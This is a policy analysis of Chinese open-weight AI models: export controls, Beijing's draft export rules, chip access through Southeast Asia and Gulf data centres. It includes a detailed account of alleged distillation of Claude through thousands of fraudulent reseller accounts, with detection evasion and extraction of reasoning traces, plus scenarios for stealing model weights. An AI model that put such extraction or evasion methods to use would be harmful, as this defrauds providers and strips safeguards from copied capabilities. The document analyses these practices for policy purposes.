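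### Does pressure make developers publish?

Many writers on Chinese AI think American restrictions push developers towards publishing their weights. A developer suspected of military ties will struggle to persuade foreign customers to send data to its servers. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own machines and need to trust the developer much less. Chip restrictions also encourage publishing. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company with too few chips struggles to serve its users while also training its next model. Publishing the weights helps because users can then run the model on their own hardware.

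In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a March 2025 Financial Times commentary, Yoon argued that open releases let Chinese companies sidestep American sanctions and benefit from improvements made by developers abroad. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* finds that the approach has worked. Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model and had some government funding, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. These cases are good evidence that free weights win users even in countries allied or friendly with the United States, but much weaker evidence that sanctions caused the developers to publish.

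Z.ai's history counts against the simple argument that sanctions push developers to publish weights. It published GLM-130B in 2022, more than two years before it was sanctioned. In its January 2025 statement, Z.ai cited that release as part of its record and promised to keep competing abroad, but did not present openness as a response to sanctions. The sanctions also haven't closed the American market to Z.ai, which offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

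DeepSeek publishes its weights although it is not on the US Entity List. American officials accuse it of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and in 2025 an interagency committee approved listing it, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Trump administration held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a June report based on a Reuters story. DeepSeek had released V4 as an open-weight model that April. Its case shows that a listing is not necessary for openness, but it does not refute the broader argument, because DeepSeek faces the same national chip controls as Z.ai and much of the same distrust.

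ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fits that broader argument less well. It is also a Chinese company subject to the chip controls, but its best models were closed as of July 2026. Alibaba kept its top model closed in the spring of 2026, promised in July to publish the next one, and in November introduced its newest flagship without releasing the weights. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have published models even though they were not under sanctions.

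Ordinary competition explains much of why developers publish weights. Once strong free models existed, rivals found it harder to keep theirs closed. Meinhardt and colleagues give the example of Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of proprietary models until the company published Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Researchers also want credibility with their peers abroad. For a non-profit such as the Beijing Academy, publishing is a normal part of the work.

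A company can publish its weights for free and still raise its prices. DIGIT reports that Z.ai raised the prices of its leading models several times in 2026 despite fierce price competition in China. Few customers have the hardware to run such large models, so many pay for hosted access even though they could download the weights for free. A leading open model also attracts a lot of attention, which Z.ai has good reason to seek because its value to investors depends so heavily on future growth. In July, its market value was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, and it was planning a second share listing in Shanghai.

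The Entity List probably had little effect on Z.ai's decision to publish. The chip shortage more plausibly encouraged openness among Chinese developers, especially small ones without large clouds of their own, though it clearly does not force them to publish. Sberbank fits the argument best, since sanctions leave it few ways to sell hosted services in the West. But its models have few downloads, which suggests that free weights attract foreign users only when the model is good enough.

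### Beijing and open weights

China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, which an American listing cannot do. Until the autumn of 2026 it had mostly encouraged them to publish. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for open source, openness and sharing. Two weeks later, Beijing's city government praised GLM-5.2 as one of the best open models in the world. Webster warns against reading too much into Xi's line, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. He infers only that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since all three were released.

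However, Reuters reported in early July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, in Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, the scope and timing were still unsettled and the limits might cover only future models.

On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the world's top ten on some measure such as performance, usage or safety.

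The first test would catch very little for now. The Chinese models with the most training computation had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Mixture-of-experts models are especially unlikely to reach it. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

A model with 36 billion active weights, as many as GigaChat Ultra Preview has, would reach 10²⁶ only after training on about 460 trillion tokens. LLaMA-13B, the base of ChatBIT, trained on about one trillion. This is presumably why the draft also counts total weights. As of October, no Z.ai model had two trillion, though ChinaTalk expects the company's next releases to reach that number. The ranking test is vague enough that it could cover Z.ai sooner. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 second in the world on a leaderboard for web development,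 and a place on one narrow ranking might be enough to meet the test.

The draft also makes generous exceptions. It excludes technology that is already public, and the ministry promises simplified procedures, including automatic licences, for open-source exports. If officials grant those licences as a formality, open releases could continue almost as before. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) cautions that companies cannot rely on the exceptions until the final rules appear. One obligation took effect at once, requiring exporters of the listed technologies to register before they transfer them or license model weights for use abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases.

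Companies have already changed some of what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before publishing them. Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights around the same time. The draft may have influenced that decision, but Alibaba had also held back its best model in the spring, before the draft existed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop open releases but is not doing so.

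### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

Sanctioned users would keep every model they already have. T-Bank could go on adapting Qwen 3, and Yandex could go on serving it to Russian businesses. They wouldn't get its successors, so they would lose little at first and more as their models aged. Developers might still publish smaller models. The large Qwen3-Coder model that Alibaba published has 480 billion weights, only about a quarter of the draft's size limit, and a bank with a modest cluster can't easily run anything much larger.

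Hosted access would remain possible because the draft does not cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through an app or an online service. A Russian company could subscribe to a model it could no longer download, if the Chinese provider was willing to risk American sanctions for the business. Chinese chip factories were reluctant to take that risk for Russian designers. The provider would also keep control of the model, so hosted access would be a poor substitute for downloaded weights if the user were a ministry or an arms maker.

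Beijing could also license weights to some countries and refuse others. Russia might then receive models that Japan or Singapore could not, in return for something China wanted. But it would depend on access that China could withdraw, instead of on weights published free for everyone. Sberbank would face less competition from free Chinese models when it offered GigaChat to foreign governments, but its engineers could no longer study the Chinese designs they have learned from.

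The Chinese military would lose very little, because export controls apply to transfers abroad and a PLA institute could ask a Chinese developer for its closed model.

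## Moonshot, Kimi K3 and distillation

Some of the capabilities of the models that Chinese developers publish may come from closed American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, of secretly training on the answers of Claude, its family of hosted models. In July Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world, and the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude again. If that is right, anyone with enough hardware can now download and run a model with some of Claude's skill, even though Anthropic has never released Claude's weights. The dispute over how much skill was transferred this way is mostly about what distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can do.

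### How distillation works

A developer who wants to copy a particular skill from a stronger model, the "teacher", often sends it thousands of variations on one kind of task. The developer throws out duplicate and wrong answers (running code is a quick way to check it) and trains the weaker model, the "student", on the rest. The developer then writes more prompts for the tasks the student still fails.

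The public data set *Kimi K2.6 Technical Reasoning AddOn 3300x* has records of this kind, with an earlier Moonshot model as the teacher. In one record, the question is about a small table of people in which John is 30 and Jane is 25. The record also includes the teacher's reasoning about which two people the question means, and the solution, an age difference of 5.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the usual loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

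loss = Σ p(v) × ln [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For example, the text so far might be "The capital of Australia is", with each city counted as one token. If the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, and the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the loss is about 0.37. Training lowers it by moving all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

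A hosted service usually returns only text. The developer sees that the teacher wrote "Canberra" but not how close it came to writing something else. What remains is ordinary next-word training, with the teacher's answer as the text:

loss = −ln q(y)

where y is the token the teacher actually wrote. For "Canberra" this is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Once in a while the teacher will write "Sydney", and the student will learn a little of that mistake. If the teacher picks its words according to its probabilities, the second loss equals the first on average, plus a fixed amount that depends only on the teacher. Both therefore pull the student in the same direction. But each answer carries much less information when the probabilities are hidden, so the developer needs more answers.

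The student learns what the answers show, including the teacher's style, its errors and possibly its name. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect explains in a podcast with the researcher Nathan Lambert that models pick up their manners from example answers, which is why some introduce themselves as Claude (Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*). The student does not receive the teacher's weights, design or training data, and it learns little about skills the prompts never called for.

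Distillation is also unlikely to copy the original model's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns. Someone collecting answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals, and the student model cannot imitate filters that run outside the original. However, the student's developer can still train it to refuse dangerous requests.

Besides having a strong teacher model write answers, developers use it to clean training data and grade the student model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. Grading matters for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The student then learns from its own attempts, which the teacher only grades.

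### What Anthropic reported

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It traced over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, over 150,000 to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' requests.

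Moonshot's prompts mostly concerned programming, data analysis, computer vision and agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks). Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, and that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek attempted the same by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the steps that might have led to it.

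This is a specific accusation, and it would be strange for Anthropic to risk making a false one. But only Anthropic has the full logs, it competes with all three companies, and it has long campaigned for tighter chip controls. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a June 2026 article in Just Security, cites similar reports from OpenAI about DeepSeek and from Google, which named nobody. These reports support the claim that the practice is widespread, but they don't provide evidence about Moonshot in particular.

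### 3.4 million exchanges in proportion

If each exchange contains 1,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would total 3.4 billion tokens. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The exchanges would equal about 0.02% of that total. Moonshot then trained *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its newest model when Anthropic made its announcement, on about 15 trillion additional tokens.

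So Moonshot's models cannot have got their general knowledge or command of language from Claude. But as with ChatBIT's 100,000 records, the comparison doesn't show that the exchanges had little effect, because a developer would normally use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, rather than for pretraining. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole fine-tuning set for R1, the DeepSeek model that drew wide attention in January 2025, had 6.4 billion tokens. By that standard, 3.4 billion tokens would be a large fine-tuning set, more than half the size of R1's.

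The assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange may also be much too low, because an agent's exchanges can include long files and many steps of work. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 each. The table applies both assumptions to each company.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Lambert's rate, as a multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
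|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |

An equal split of the data among the three companies would give each about 8 to 21 times as much as R1's fine-tuning set, so CNAS exaggerates when it claims that the divided total exceeded that set "by orders of magnitude". By Anthropic's counts, DeepSeek took less data than R1's set contains, but Moonshot's share is still large. None of these figures measures how many answers Moonshot kept after filtering, or how many it collected without being caught.

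The volume of copied answers is a poor guide to how much a model gained from them. Measuring the gain properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and CNAS concedes that outsiders lack both the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Test results do not settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. Copying could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

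CNAS falls back on motive, arguing that companies in a cutthroat market would hardly go to this trouble for no benefit. But even a small benefit might well be enough. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, even 85 billion tokens would cost about $2.1 million, and by July Moonshot was preparing to raise money at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, arguing that Moonshot would do this even if it helped only a little.

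Lambert and Brand doubt that distillation helps much. They accept that Chinese developers use Claude's answers for supervised fine-tuning and gain from it, perhaps a few months in a particular field. But most progress now comes from reinforcement learning, which needs millions of attempts, and sending them all to a top American model for grading would be slow and extremely expensive. Lambert adds that researchers don't know how to choose a good teacher model. He says the best public set of example answers still comes from an old and fairly small model, and attempts to improve on that set with stronger teachers have mostly disappointed.

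Lambert and Brand both favour open models and want governments to leave distillation alone, so they are not neutral either. Their argument about cost is sound for routine grading but weaker for a small number of difficult tasks, where a good grader might be worth paying for. Anthropic did find DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers.

### From the memorandum to the threat of sanctions

On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. According to CNAS, the bill treats copying by "entities of concern" as a threat to national security and directs the government to identify, punish and deter it. The bill was still a proposal when CNAS wrote about it in June. The day after the committee vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns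 to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", conducted mainly from China. The office promised to help American companies and impose consequences on the foreign ones.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). K3 topped a web programming leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though Moonshot acknowledges in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trails both overall. At first customers could use K3 only on Moonshot's servers, but the company promised to release the weights by 27 July.

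Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, made his accusation in a post on X on 22 July. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com reprint of a story from The Next Web, quotes the main points. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for copying American models, switched between methods of access to avoid detection, and distilled Fable to build K3. He also wrote that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely" for training.

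As reported, the post did not include the number of exchanges or an explanation of how officials traced them, so it is harder to assess than Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot did not respond to The Next Web's request for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the accusation, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that Chinese companies caught illegally copying American AI could be sanctioned or added to the Entity List. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that the Commerce Department's export office was already investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through unofficial channels. Moonshot still published K3's weights on 27 July.

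### Could Fable 5 have taught K3?

Critics of the White House's account, among them the machine-learning researcher Elie Bakouch and the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, have pointed to the short time Fable 5 was available before K3's launch. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June under an American export order and restored it on 1 July, 15 days before K3 appeared. Fable had also been available briefly before the withdrawal. Play Podcasts' listing for *Interconnects* includes an episode about it dated 9 June, three days before the order. The two periods add up to less than three weeks of ordinary access.

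The order of K3's training makes this a strong objection. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, covering general, programming and agent tasks at three levels of effort, and distilled them into one. Because Moonshot owned all nine teachers, it could use their full probabilities, which it could never get from Claude.

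Fable's answers would have been most useful in supervised fine-tuning, which came before an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, reports that K3 attempted its tasks in 51.2 million sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, during training and testing. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up low-level chip code late in development, so a capable K3 existed some time before the launch. Moonshot could hardly have fitted all this into the first half of July.

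Collecting answers takes much less time than training on them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot could have done the same with Fable and used the answers for some late corrections. Footnotes to Moonshot's launch announcement show that it tested Fable 5 on several sets of tasks, so Moonshot or someone working for it evidently had access. But companies normally test rivals' models to compare scores, and doing so isn't evidence that Moonshot trained on Fable's answers.

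The dates also don't rule out copying from older Claude models. Moonshot could have collected answers from those for months, and Anthropic says it had taken some by February. Most likely, K3 learned something from Claude, but rather little of it from Fable. Mowshowitz agrees that Claude clearly contributed to K3 and that this explains far from all of K3's abilities, but he thinks most of the copied material probably came from Fable, which is hard to reconcile with the dates.

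Other explanations for K3's strength are easier to document. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, compared with one trillion and 32 billion for Kimi K2. Moonshot estimates in the report that changes to the design, data and training make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. Outsiders can examine the design, but Moonshot has not disclosed the training data, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Those data would settle the argument about Claude.

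### From scarce chips to a public file

American officials and researchers tend to see these developments as linked. Export controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, which gives them more reason to copy capabilities that others have paid to develop. When they publish the resulting models, anyone can use them, including people Anthropic would refuse to serve.

The first half of the chain is plausible. Just Security describes distillation as one of a series of Chinese responses to the controls, following stockpiling, smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. CNAS adds that when Claude generates training data, the computing happens on American machines, which leaves the distilling lab's own chips free for other work. Moonshot was evidently short of computing power in July, since it had to stop taking new subscribers soon after K3's launch.

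Copied answers are of no use without chips to train on them. Anthropic makes this point and concludes that the chip controls should stay, because they limit copying as well as ordinary training. Copying therefore complements chips more than it replaces them, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring both copied answers and chips. Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers' supply of computing power had grown considerably in the previous six to nine months, through smuggling and rented machines abroad. If so, K3 may owe more to leaks in the chip controls than to copying Claude. Even a developer with all the chips it wanted would have reason to copy a better model for a couple of million dollars, so the controls can explain only part of the incentive to copy.

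Anthropic also claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but nobody has measured this. If the claim were true, a ban on copying would slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot would still have published K3 without copying, in a slightly weaker form, if Lambert and Brand are closer to the truth.

The second half of the chain can be observed directly. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face. By early August, another user had posted a copy of the files there, along with the description from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, like Z.ai, can keep selling hosted access.

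"Everyone" is a slight exaggeration. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* puts the cost of suitable equipment at $4–6 million. A ministry or a large bank could pay that, even under sanctions, if it could find someone to sell it the chips. Smaller users will depend on a company that hosts K3, or will use K3 to train a smaller model.

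Publishing K3's weights makes that further training easier. Anyone who runs K3 on their own machines can read its probabilities for every token, so they can use the more informative of the two losses, and they don't need false accounts. A new student model can therefore learn a skill from K3 much more efficiently than Moonshot extracted it from Claude through millions of text-only exchanges. That skill will be mixed with the results of Moonshot's other training, which probably account for most of K3's abilities.

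### What sanctions on Moonshot would do

Just Security recommends first adding Moonshot to the Entity List. The government would need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company had acted against American security or foreign policy interests. If Moonshot did not change its behaviour, the article suggests a new sanctions programme that would first target the people and resellers involved and eventually impose full blocking sanctions. Other laws fit the conduct less well. It is unclear whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone from China to court. The article also acknowledges the objection that American developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet.

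As with Z.ai, a listing would restrict Moonshot's purchases but would not stop people from downloading K3, and it would do little about the machines in Thailand. Full blocking sanctions would also make it unclear whether American companies could keep hosting K3, because the question about informational materials is unresolved.

The threat matters more for Moonshot's plans than for K3 itself. In July the company was expected to list in Hong Kong within six months, and few international investors would want shares in a company that might soon be blocked. Moonshot would also need a great many chips to build a successor to K3.

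American businesses acted while the government was still deciding. On 24 July Huang shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. On 20 August Nvidia (2026) began offering K3 on its own platform. It would probably not have done so if it expected sanctions on Moonshot within weeks. The US government does not appear to have imposed any since.

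Beijing may itself restrict exports of K3's successors. K3 is well over the two-trillion-weight limit in China's draft export controls, so another model of its size would need an export licence under those rules, unless officials allowed it as an open-source export.

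## Access through companies in third countries

The White House accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Other Chinese companies get American AI technology openly through Singapore or Malaysia, under ordinary contracts. A company in a third country can pass on chips, or rent out time on chips that stay where they are. It can also buy hosted access to a model on behalf of a Chinese parent, or hold the weights if an American developer runs a model in its data centre. There is good public evidence about chips and hosted access, but very little about weights.

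### Hosted access in Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The subsidiaries bought hosted access, so they did not receive the model weights.

The sales were lawful even though all three parents are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, because that list mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy. Export controls on AI software depended on the customer's name and location, and Singapore was not a restricted destination. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* adds that American rules restricted access to a few of the newest models, including GPT-5.6 and Fable, but did not generally forbid supplying AI software to Chinese companies.

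The providers' own rules differ. OpenAI blocks users in mainland China and, according to the Atlantic Council, in Hong Kong. Elsewhere it serves some Chinese-owned companies if it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse, and it told the Financial Times that nationality alone should not decide access. Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and any foreign companies they own.

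In June OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it reported them to the US government. OpenAI disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it in July, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. It is not clear whether the suspended users worked for the Singapore subsidiary or how many answers they had collected.

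Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep Alibaba out either, if Anthropic's allegation is right. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is nearly twice the total Anthropic attributed in February to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Alibaba has not commented.

A ban based on ownership stops only customers who are truthful about their owners. OpenAI knew that some of its customers belonged to Alibaba and could examine their traffic, whereas Anthropic first had to find the accounts. But an openly accepted customer also gets a reliable supply of answers, and suspending it later does not recover the answers it has already saved. Neither company knows how much distillation it failed to notice, so nobody can say which policy allows more.

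### Chips: Megaspeed and Apex

American chip controls already take ownership into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company is elsewhere. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for example, could not buy Nvidia's best chips without the exporter obtaining a licence.

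Chinese companies were apparently able to rent AI chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. But The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they must customise a model in China if the work uses a Chinese client's data.

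Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, grew very large on this trade. In January 2024, Megaspeed signed a service agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary that Alibaba had set up in July 2023. In June 2024, Megaspeed received a prepayment of up to $474 million from Apex, and customs records show its first imports of Nvidia servers in the same month. It reportedly went on to buy about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than a thousand times the cash it held in its first year. It rented much of the computing power to Alibaba.

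CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* gives a far larger prepayment, about $4.2 billion. That figure comes from an unnamed source and includes payments to other companies, so it may not conflict with the $474 million in Singapore's corporate records.

In return, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged assets to Apex as security, including IT and network equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. A person close to Alibaba described the prepayment as a kind of deposit, which small cloud companies often require before they order chips. That is plausible, but the arrangement also means that Alibaba, which could not buy the chips without a licence, helped finance another company's purchase of them and held a claim on some of that company's equipment.

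On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The notice does not describe any violation by Apex, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times pointed out. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. The department needs to find only a risk, so Alibaba's denial does not fully answer it. But renting out computing power in Malaysia is different from shipping the chips to China. There is good evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, but that it smuggled chips to China remains a suspicion after an investigation that began in 2024.

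The listing also came late. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to Raj in *Explained*. The department made the listing 17 months after that.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia's chips, because most are made in Taiwan and the department left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues, however, that a separate rule already puts advanced AI chips under American jurisdiction wherever they are made. Megaspeed would therefore need a licence anyway, and the listing makes officials likely to refuse it. This seems right for the best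 chips, but the lack of a Footnote 4 designation may still leave Megaspeed free to buy some weaker foreign-made chips and networking equipment.

Neither side's argument affects the machines Megaspeed already has. Malaysia may do more about them, because its trade ministry said it would advise data centre operators not to give the seven companies space or services.

The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November matters more for future rentals. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with Chinese parents. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, and adds up the results for all the chips. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is

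12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Megaspeed's $4.6 billion would have bought about 92,000 chips, assuming $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server. A chip seller must now find out who owns the customers of the data centre it supplies. If the data centre refuses to say, officials will presume that the seller knew about any Chinese users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also claims that its 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the bureau advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations. So some rentals that both parties thought lawful may have broken the rule.

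The new rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, and officials will decide licence applications case by case. In an interview with Schneider in *Jensen Returns*, Peter Harrell, another former Biden official, worries that the administration will grant so many licences that the rule will restrict very little.

### Weights in Gulf data centres

A provider that serves a model from a foreign data centre must put a copy of the weights there. Its customers still receive only hosted access, but the people who run the data centre work close to the servers that hold the weights. The provider can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips must decrypt them to run the model. Some chips can do this inside a protected area, which makes copying harder but not impossible. The risk of theft therefore depends heavily on who owns the building, who administers the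 servers and who can enter the server room.

American companies have made their most prominent arrangements of this kind in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a member of the royal family. Before the deal, G42 promised to cut its ties with Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company on the Entity List, stop buying Chinese equipment and give up its investments in Chinese companies. Under plans announced in May 2025, G42 is to build a data centre called Stargate UAE for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The American companies would thus control servers on a site controlled by a company with close ties to the Emirati state.

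Officials have not published the details of the security terms, so outsiders cannot judge whether the terms protect weights or only stop someone from moving the chips. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. The Saudi company Humain received the same allowance. Smith said Microsoft had met "very strict conditions" for its own chips in the Emirates.

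In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its rules for the Emirates. Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, may now receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may do so too, for 270 days. Their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*.

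These rules cover chips. An earlier American rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government stopped enforcing it in 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026.

A host country could come under pressure if it depended on a company that the United States restricts. If its mobile networks ran on Huawei equipment, for example, China could threaten to delay spare parts unless the host obtained a copy of a model for it. The host's government could then order the data centre's owner to let a technician into the server room, or send in police on the pretext of an inspection. G42's promise to drop Huawei reduces this risk for G42 but does not bind other Emirati companies or the state. Some officials in the Trump administration objected to the Gulf deals because of both countries' continuing ties to Beijing.

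The Emirates also have strong reasons to refuse such a demand. G42 needs Washington to renew its approval in 2027, and Abu Dhabi could lose its supply of American chips if it were caught helping to copy a model. But that threat deters Abu Dhabi only if the developer would notice the copying.

No leak of weights from the Gulf appears in the published accounts of these agreements.

### The comparison with spyware

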